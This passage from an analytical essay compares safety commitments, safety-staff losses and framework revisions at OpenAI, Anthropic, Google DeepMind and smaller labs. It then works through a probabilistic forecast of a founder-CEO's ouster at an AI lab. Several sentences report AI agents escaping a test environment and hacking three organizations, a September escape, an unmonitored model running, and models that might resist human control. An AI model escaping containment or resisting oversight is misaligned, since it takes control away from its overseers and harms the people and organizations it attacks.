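| First safety framework | December 2023 | September 2023 | May 2024 |
| Framework linked its safeguards to what rivals do | By April 2025 | By October 2024 | By February 2025 |
| Grade, December 2024 | D+ | C | D+ |
| Grade, December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C |

Anthropic is the best example of a lab weakening its safety promises without a leadership crisis. In September 2023 it promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever other companies did. In February 2026, with the same founders still in place, including the chief executive, it replaced that unilateral commitment with published safety goals and regular risk reports. It argued that the world might end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others went on. Critics said the company was under commercial pressure and had given up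 the promise that set it apart.

Google DeepMind moved in a similar direction, and its record is also mixed. In February 2025 it described the safeguards in its framework as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if other developers adopted them too. The next month Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, about three weeks before publishing any safety report on it. Members of the British parliament later accused the company of breaking a commitment it had made at an international summit. But in September 2025 DeepMind extended its framework to cover harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control.

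All three labs tied their safeguards to their rivals' behaviour within about six months of each other, and OpenAI was the last to do so. OpenAI's 2023 leadership crisis therefore can't be necessary for that change. It can't be necessary for serious incidents either, since TechSpot notes that Anthropic has admitted its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations.

OpenAI's treatment of safety staff stands out more. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind is known to have dissolved a flagship safety team or dismissed two groups of safety researchers over leaks. Anthropic has had public resignations too, including that of Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team and warned in February 2026 that the world was in peril. Part of the difference may be that less becomes public at the other labs, especially Google DeepMind, where long non-compete periods in Britain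 give people who leave a reason to stay quiet.

Converting the grades into points shows the limits of the method. On the usual American scale D+ is 1.3, C is 2.0 and C+ is 2.3. OpenAI's grade rose by 1.0, Anthropic's by 0.3 and Google DeepMind's by 0.7, so the estimated effect is

1.0 − (0.3 + 0.7) / 2 = +0.5

OpenAI's safety rating rose by half a grade between editions of the index, but this isn't evidence that the crisis improved its safety. The first grades came a year after the crisis, so they can't be used to compare OpenAI's standing before and after it. The index also changed its criteria between editions.

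A longer series of ratings wouldn't fix the small sample, which is one lab that had a crisis and two that didn't. If the crisis had no effect and each lab was equally likely to have the worst record, OpenAI would still come last one time in three. Even a large difference between the three labs wouldn't be strong statistical evidence by itself.

The crisis affected OpenAI's rivals too. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, so the comparison may count the same loss twice, once as harm to OpenAI and once as a gain for its rival. It could also miss an effect. If Altman's return led OpenAI to release products faster, and this pressure helped to persuade Anthropic to drop its pledge, then the crisis made safety worse at both labs and the difference between them would not show it. The comparison can show that labs may weaken their commitments without a leadership shock, but not how much weaker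 or stronger OpenAI's would have been if the board had never acted.

### Changes at smaller labs

Other AI companies have lost leaders, but few had a detailed safety policy beforehand, and nearly all changed their business at the same time.

Stability AI, which makes image generators, has the most useful record. Emad Mostaque, its founder, resigned as chief executive in March 2024 after investors pressed him to go. A month later the company signed a set of child-safety principles, and in July 2025 it banned the use of its technology for sexually explicit content. These steps are weak evidence that the new management was stricter, because OpenAI, Google and others signed the same principles, and Stability AI had already removed much of the explicit material from its training data in 2022, under Mostaque.

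Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder and chief executive of Inflection AI, left for Microsoft in March 2024 and took most of the staff with him. Two months later, under a new chief executive, Inflection joined other companies in promising to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but it published none by the deadline. By then it was selling to businesses and no longer competing to build the most capable models, which probably explains the broken promise better than any change in its leaders' attitude to safety.

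More than half of xAI's other co-founders had left by early 2026, but Elon Musk remained in control. The company published a draft safety framework in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for a final version and issued one in August. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one the following month. The delays began before most of the departures, which suggests that Musk had more influence on safety than the co-founders who left.

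Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, both founded by former OpenAI leaders, had published too little for a comparison. Sutskever took over as chief executive of Safe Superintelligence in July 2025, when Daniel Gross left for Meta. The company had originally planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, but that November Sutskever said he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually. The new title is unlikely to have changed his mind, since he had been the company's leading figure from the start. Thinking Machines lost its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, and other founders in January 2026, but Mira Murati stayed in charge.

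### How a crisis could affect safety

The 2023 crisis could have changed OpenAI's safety practice through the board, the staff or Altman's own position. Competition and incidents could have changed it without any crisis. These explanations lead to different predictions about when OpenAI's practice would change and whether other labs' practice would change too.

Formal oversight grew after Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left OpenAI's board, whereas it should have weakened if the new board was the main cause. The directors set up the safety committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. It is less clear how often the committee has used its power. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the head of safety publicly explained the decision, citing test results. A board with a formal safety committee can still hesitate to confront a chief executive whom its predecessors failed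 to remove.

There is better evidence that the crisis led to the loss of safety staff, at least in 2024. The departures came within months of the crisis, and one of the people who left had taken part in it. OpenAI also differs most from its rivals on this measure. The link to the events of 2026 is much weaker, since OpenAI had the money and two years to hire replacements.

Altman's stronger position could weaken or strengthen safety at OpenAI. A chief executive whom the board can't easily remove is freer to overrule safety advice. Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders may reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, though no rejection has become public. His security also makes it easier to accept a costly delay, because disappointed investors are less of a threat. In September 2026 Altman supported Dario Amodei's call to slow development so that safeguards could catch up, though after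 the July breach he had good reasons to do so whatever his standing with the board.

Competition best explains the changes in written commitments, because labs with and without a crisis made similar changes at about the same time, and each referred to what rivals might do. The law is now another cause that labs share. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law. A new chief executive could rewrite these voluntary practices but would have much less freedom to change those the law requires.

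The timing of the 2026 changes fits the security incidents far better than it fits the leadership crisis. OpenAI began treating the Hugging Face breach as a security emergency on 5 July and announced the first pause 44 days later. The second pause began on the day of the September escape. By then, Altman had been back for almost three years. The monitoring, the new shutdown system and the isolation of training from the internet all address faults that these two incidents exposed, and a different chief executive would have faced the same faults. We can't tell from the public record whether that person would have acted sooner or kept the unmonitored model from running.

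## A worked forecast of a leadership shock at an AI lab

Suppose the board of a leading AI lab removes its founder-CEO tomorrow. The founder has too few votes to replace the directors. The board cites personal conduct, gives few details and appoints another executive as interim CEO. That evening, before the staff have responded, a forecaster estimates the probability that the founder will be back within 30 days, that the lab will lose unusually many researchers within a year, and that it will loosen its published safety framework within a year.

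Each number in the forecast is either measured (counted or estimated from data) or judged (an informed guess). A result that depends on a judged number also counts as judged.

### Wording the questions

**Reinstatement.** The answer is yes if the founder formally holds the title of chief executive again by the end of the 30th day. Polymarket's contract on Altman depended on whether he "resumes his role" by the end of 2023, according to Struct's *Sam back as CEO of OpenAI*. The rules of Kalshi's *OpenAI new CEO by December 2024?* (2023) required only an announcement and excluded interim chief executives. OpenAI announced its agreement with Altman on 21 November, but he formally resumed the job on 29 November, as 凤凰网 reports. A question with a ten-day deadline would therefore have resolved yes if it required only an announcement, but no if it required him to have resumed the job.

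**Researcher losses.** The answer is yes if the share of researchers who leave in the year after the removal is at least 10 percentage points higher than the share who left in the year before it. Researchers are everyone the lab credited on its papers and model reports in the previous 12 months. Anyone who resigns but is back by the end of the year counts as having stayed. If the share in the year before the removal is 15% (judged), the threshold is 25%.

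**The safety framework.** Louis Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced individual commitments from one version of a lab's framework to the next. The answer is yes if, in any new version within the year, more of the existing commitments are weakened, removed or moved to another document than are strengthened. OpenAI's 2025 revision meets this test, with 30 commitments weakened, removed or moved and 2 strengthened.

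The forecaster should save a copy of the framework on the first day, because Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without giving it a new version label. The developer's own summary isn't enough to settle the question, because summaries omitted 64% of the important changes or mentioned the topic without making clear what had changed. They were more likely to do this when a commitment became weaker. The question covers only the framework's text, not whether the company follows it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that many commitments are too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them.

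### Rates from a handful of cases

A raw percentage from a few cases is often too extreme. Three successes in three cases don't justify a forecast of 100%. A standard rule for small samples, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is

estimated rate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

This is the best estimate if every rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before the cases were counted. It moves estimates from small samples strongly towards 50% and has almost no effect on those from large samples.

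Three of the five founder-CEOs with known campaigns supporting them returned within a month, which gives a probability of 4/7, or 57%, under Laplace's rule of succession. Automattic is a disputed case because the board put Matt Mullenweg on leave rather than dismissing him. Dropping it gives 3/6, or 50%. Failed campaigns missing from the list matter far more than whether Automattic is included, and the rule can't correct for them.

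| Failed campaigns missing from the list (judged) | With Automattic | Without Automattic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4/7 = 57% | 3/6 = 50% |
| Three in four | 4/13 = 31% | 3/12 = 25% |
| Nine in ten | 4/25 = 16% | 3/24 = 13% |

The starting rate is 20% (judged), the middle of the 15% to 25% range suggested earlier for founders with a public campaign and only an interim successor in place.

The framework question has better data. Nine of the 12 revisions that Zhu traced were loosenings, so the rule gives 10/14, or 71%. The most disputable loosening changed only one commitment in a ten-day-old xAI draft, and dropping it lowers the estimate only to 69%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind alone had four loosenings in five revisions, for which the rule gives 5/7, also 71%. But Zhu left out most of the revisions that Anthropic published with every edit marked, so the rate may not apply to minor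 updates.

That 71% is a rate per revision, and the question covers a year:

chance of loosening = chance of a revision × chance that the revision loosens

Europe's code of practice for AI developers requires the companies that sign it to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months. I judge the chance of a revision to be 85%. If a revision has a 71% chance of loosening the framework, a lab without a leadership shock has a 0.85 × 0.71 = 60% chance of loosening its framework.

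The three labs' histories lead to a similar estimate. Between them, the labs had completed seven full years with a framework by September 2026, and at least four of those years included a loosening. The rule gives 5/9 (56%), or 6/9 (67%) if Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision, which Zhu didn't trace, also counts. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these three labs and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development. A lab can't drop the same pledge twice, which is a reason not to forecast much above 60%.

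Nobody has measured how many researchers leave an AI lab after its founder's ouster. The nearest figures are for senior managers at listed companies, where a change of chief executive added about 4 percentage points to departures, or 11 if the successor was a relative newcomer. Suppose that a permanent replacement at an AI lab adds 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 (both judged). The chance of at least 10 extra points is then

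1 − Φ((10 − 8) / 10) ≈ 42%

where Φ is again the normal distribution's cumulative probability. The forecast rounds this to 40%. If the founder returns, an average of 2 extra points and a standard deviation of 6 give about 10%. In an ordinary year, an average of zero and the same standard deviation give 5%.

### Adjusting the chance of reinstatement

A 20% chance is odds of 0.25. The forecaster multiplies those odds by a ratio for each way this lab differs from the companies used to calculate the starting rate, and sets every ratio by judgment.

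| Factor | At this lab | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Control rights | The founder can't vote the directors out | 0.8 |
| Staff leverage | Rivals would hire the researchers, but nobody has organized yet | 2 |
| Ready successor | Only an interim chief executive | 1 |
| Stated reason | Personal conduct, with few details | 1 |

0.25 × 0.8 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 0.40

Odds of 0.40 are a probability of 29%, which the rest of the forecast rounds to 30%.

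The ratio for control rights is below 1 because Mullenweg, one of the three founders who returned, had the votes to replace his board. Staff leverage gets a ratio of only 2 because Altman's return already helped to set the starting rate. Having an interim chief executive gets a ratio of 1 because the starting rate already assumes that the company has one.

A permanent successor who had already signed would justify a ratio of about 0.1, bringing the chance down to 4%. A strong candidate who hadn't signed wouldn't justify a ratio that low. On the day Huang resigned, Kalshi's traders gave Ian Buck, Nvidia's head of high-performance computing, a 37% chance of succeeding him, according to *Betting markets see a longtime Nvidia insider as the favorite* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The board never appointed Buck, and Huang returned 11 days after resigning.

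### The three branches

By day 30, the founder may be chief executive again, or the lab may have a permanent successor whom the founder has stopped contesting. The forecast counts any other outcome as an open dispute. Dov Charney and Travis Kalanick, the two founder-CEOs whose campaigns failed, still had no permanent successor after a month. But long fights attract more coverage than short ones, so these two cases may overstate how often disputes last that long. The forecast therefore splits the remaining 70% equally between an accepted successor and an open dispute.

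The control rights, staff leverage, successor and stated reason affect the two one-year questions mainly through these branches. The last row gives the forecast for the same lab without a shock.

| Branch | Chance of branch | Unusual researcher losses | Lab revises framework | Revision loosens it | Framework loosened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstated | 30% | 10% | 90% | 75% | 68% |
| Replaced | 35% | 40% | 95% | 71% | 67% |
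| Still contested | 35% | 50% | 80% | 71% | 57% |
| No shock | n/a | 5% | 85% | 71% | 60% |

The 71% comes from measured counts and the small-sample rule, but applying it to a particular branch is a judgement, as is everything else in the table. A new permanent chief executive is the most likely to rewrite the framework, since companies tend to change strategy under new leaders. A lab in the middle of a leadership fight has less time to do so. The 75% allows for a weaker board after the founder's return and for the loss of safety staff who supported the removal.

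The chance of a loosened framework is the sum of the three branches, each weighted by its probability:

0.30 × 68 + 0.35 × 67 + 0.35 × 57 ≈ 64%

Without the shock it is 60%, so the predicted effect of the removal is an increase of 4 percentage points. The same calculation for researcher losses gives

0.30 × 10 + 0.35 × 40 + 0.35 × 50 ≈ 35%

against 5% without the shock, an effect of 30 points.

The removal therefore changes the forecast for staff far more than the forecast for written policy, because labs often loosen their frameworks anyway. On these figures, the probability of a looser framework is 64% with the ouster and 60% without it, so a looser framework a year later is only weak evidence that the ouster caused the change.

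The chance of a loosened framework is much less certain than the gap between the forecasts with and without a shock. Nine of the 12 revisions loosened a framework, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 91%. At 47%, the chance would be about 40% without a shock and 43% with one. But the gap depends on judgments about how the branches differ, and small changes in those judgments could erase it.

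### A founder with the votes, and a removal over safety

Now suppose the founder holds a majority of the votes for directors. Mullenweg said in 2024 that he controlled 84% of the voting power at Automattic. Dina reports that he was back in charge 33 hours and 20 minutes after the board put him on leave. Two directors resigned. He removed a third and dismissed the finance chief who had briefly replaced him.

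Raising the control ratio from 0.8 to 8 (judged) brings the odds of reinstatement to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. The estimate shouldn't be much higher, because directors who move against a founder with this much power probably have an unusual reason. The company might urgently need money from investors who refuse to work with the founder, as WeWork did.

With a 10% probability on each of the other branches, the chance of a loosened framework rises to 67%. If the founder also fills the board with allies, the chance that a revision loosens the framework might be 80% instead of 75% (a judgment), which would raise the overall chance of a loosened framework to 70%. The chance of unusual researcher losses falls to 17%, because the founder's supporters have no reason to leave.

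Anthropic is closer to the original case than to this one. Its founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, but those votes elect only three of its seven directors.

In the second variation, the founder again lacks the votes, but the board says it acted because the founder overruled safety staff, and it publishes some evidence. Part of the research staff would probably agree with the board, which would make a united threat to leave harder to organize. A ratio of 0.6 for the stated reason, set by judgment, lowers the chance of reinstatement to about 20%, with 40% for each of the other two branches.

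The branches now differ much more on safety policy. A founder who returns has defeated the people who wanted stricter rules, so the chance of a loosened safety framework might be 72%. A successor whom the board chose for being more careful would revise the framework soon, but perhaps only 45% of such revisions would loosen it, which puts the overall chance of loosening at 43%. While the dispute lasts, that chance might be 48%. All of these percentages are estimates based on judgment.

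0.20 × 72 + 0.40 × 43 + 0.40 × 48 ≈ 51%

| | No shock | Original case | Founder controls the votes | Removal over safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstated within 30 days | n/a | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| Unusual researcher losses | 5% | 35% | 17% | 38% |
| Framework loosened | 60% | 64% | 67% | 51% |
| Effect on framework, in points | n/a | +4 | +7 | −9 |

The 9-point improvement depends on the board's chosen successor actually being stricter. If successors loosen frameworks as often as everyone else, the forecast goes back up to 64%. This is a real possibility, because competition and commercial pressure would remain after the founder had gone.

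The forecaster should use the reason the board states on the first day, because the true reason may never be settled. Astral Codex Ten's *Multiple Alt-ernatives* describes a market on why OpenAI's board fired Altman. Users kept adding overlapping answers until the prices meant very little. A later version with a fixed set of mutually exclusive answers worked better.

### What the markets expected of Altman and Huang

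Traders changed their minds about Altman several times in four days and gave Huang low odds until the morning of his return.

| Time | Market and question | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2023, after OpenAI chose Emmett Shear | Polymarket: Altman back by the end of 2023 | 10% |
| Around midday the same day | Polymarket: same question | 18% |
| Late that day | Polymarket: same question | 55% |
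| 21 November 2023, last close before the deal | Kalshi: Altman the next permanent chief executive | 76% |
| Soon after Huang's resignation | Polymarket: Huang back by the end of 2026 | 10.8% |
| 16 November 2026 | Polymarket: same question | 12% |
| 16 November 2026 | Kalshi: Huang the next chief executive | 18% |
| Evening of 22 November 2026 | Polymarket: Huang the next chief executive | 11% |
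| Early on 23 November 2026 | Polymarket: same question | 19% |

The 10% price for Altman comes from CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023), which links the fall to the news of Shear's appointment. Shear was only an interim chief executive, and traders may have overestimated him as an obstacle. Forecasts had already differed before the appointment. Less than a day after the firing, *Yesterday OpenAI fired its CEO* summarized market forecasts of a return within a year as "Probably not". A commenter in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported a figure of 50% from Manifold, a play-money betting site.

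Kalshi's *But can they predict which board members will survive the coming purge?* presents Altman's return as a "foregone conclusion" for its traders. Its market opened at 4:45 p.m. on Monday 20 November, after most of the weekend's uncertainty had passed. By then Polymarket's price had recovered to about 50%, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023). Kalshi's market also covered a return by the end of 2024, a year later than Polymarket's deadline, which may explain part of its higher price.

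Forecasting sites that ask for probabilities instead of bets left a less useful record. Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026?* shows a final forecast of 99% from 179 people, but that figure may date from after the news of his return. Forecasters on another Metaculus question gave a 93% chance that most of OpenAI's directors would leave by 1 December 2023, and most of them did.

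On 16 November, Pringle reported that traders gave Huang a 40% chance of returning by the end of 2027. They thought a comeback was quite possible but expected it to take much longer. They had also been wrong about his departure. On 9 November, Grigera Naón reported, Polymarket traders saw a 16% chance that it would be announced by the end of the year, and Nvidia announced it three days later.

### Scoring a forecast

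The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Polymarket's early price for Huang's return by the end of 2026 was 10.8%, and he returned, so the score is

(0.108 − 1)² ≈ 0.80

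That is a bad score, but even a sound forecast of 10.8% will sometimes get it. If the event really has a 10.8% chance, the forecast scores 0.80 when it happens and about 0.01 when it doesn't, for an average of

0.108 × 0.80 + 0.892 × 0.01 ≈ 0.10

No other forecast would have a lower average score in that situation, so forecasters do best by stating what they really believe. This is the score's main advantage. Judging the traders requires their average score over many founders, including those who never returned.

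The low price for Altman's return on 20 November 2023, about 10%, would score 0.81. Two events with chances of about 10% should both happen only about once in 100 pairs, but these two forecasts are weak evidence that markets underrate quick returns. They are well known because the founders came back, and 10% was close to Altman's lowest price. A fair test would include every such market, using its price on the day it opened.

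The 30% forecast for the hypothetical founder will score 0.49 if the founder returns in time and 0.09 if not. Nobody can score the predicted 4-point effect on the safety framework, because the same lab can't go through the year both with and without the shock. Metaculus (2023) had a related problem when it asked whether OpenAI would announce a solution to the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence by June 2027 if Altman was its next permanent chief executive. Altman got the job, so forecasts for OpenAI under anyone else can never be checked.

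### What to watch in the first week

The table shows how much each sign, taken alone, should change the 30% chance of reinstatement. The ratios are judged.

| Sign | Ratio | New chance |
|---|---|---|
| Most researchers threaten in writing to leave, and a rival offers to hire them | 6 | 72% |
| The interim chief executive openly supports the founder | 3 | 56% |
| The founder announces a new job or company | 0.5 | 18% |
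| The board publishes detailed evidence that persuades many of the staff | 0.4 | 15% |
| A permanent successor signs a contract | 0.1 | 4% |

The ratio of 6 is large, but Polymarket's traders made a bigger adjustment in 2023. Altman's price rose from 10% to 55% in 24 hours, an elevenfold increase in the odds, as most employees threatened to leave and talks about his return continued. The ratio for a new job is 0.5 rather than lower because Altman returned after Microsoft announced it was hiring him, and because a founder can use an outside offer to pressure the board.

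Signs that depend on each other need a single joint likelihood ratio. An interim chief executive is more likely to support the founder once most of the staff have signed a letter, so the joint ratio for those two signs should be well below 18.

Actual resignations matter more than signatures for forecasting researcher losses. The framework forecast should move less in the first week, unless the board removed the founder over safety. A mass threat to leave raises the chance of a loosened framework only from 64% to 66% if the dispute is about personal conduct. If it is about safety, the threat raises that chance from 51% to 61%, because it makes the founder's return much more likely.
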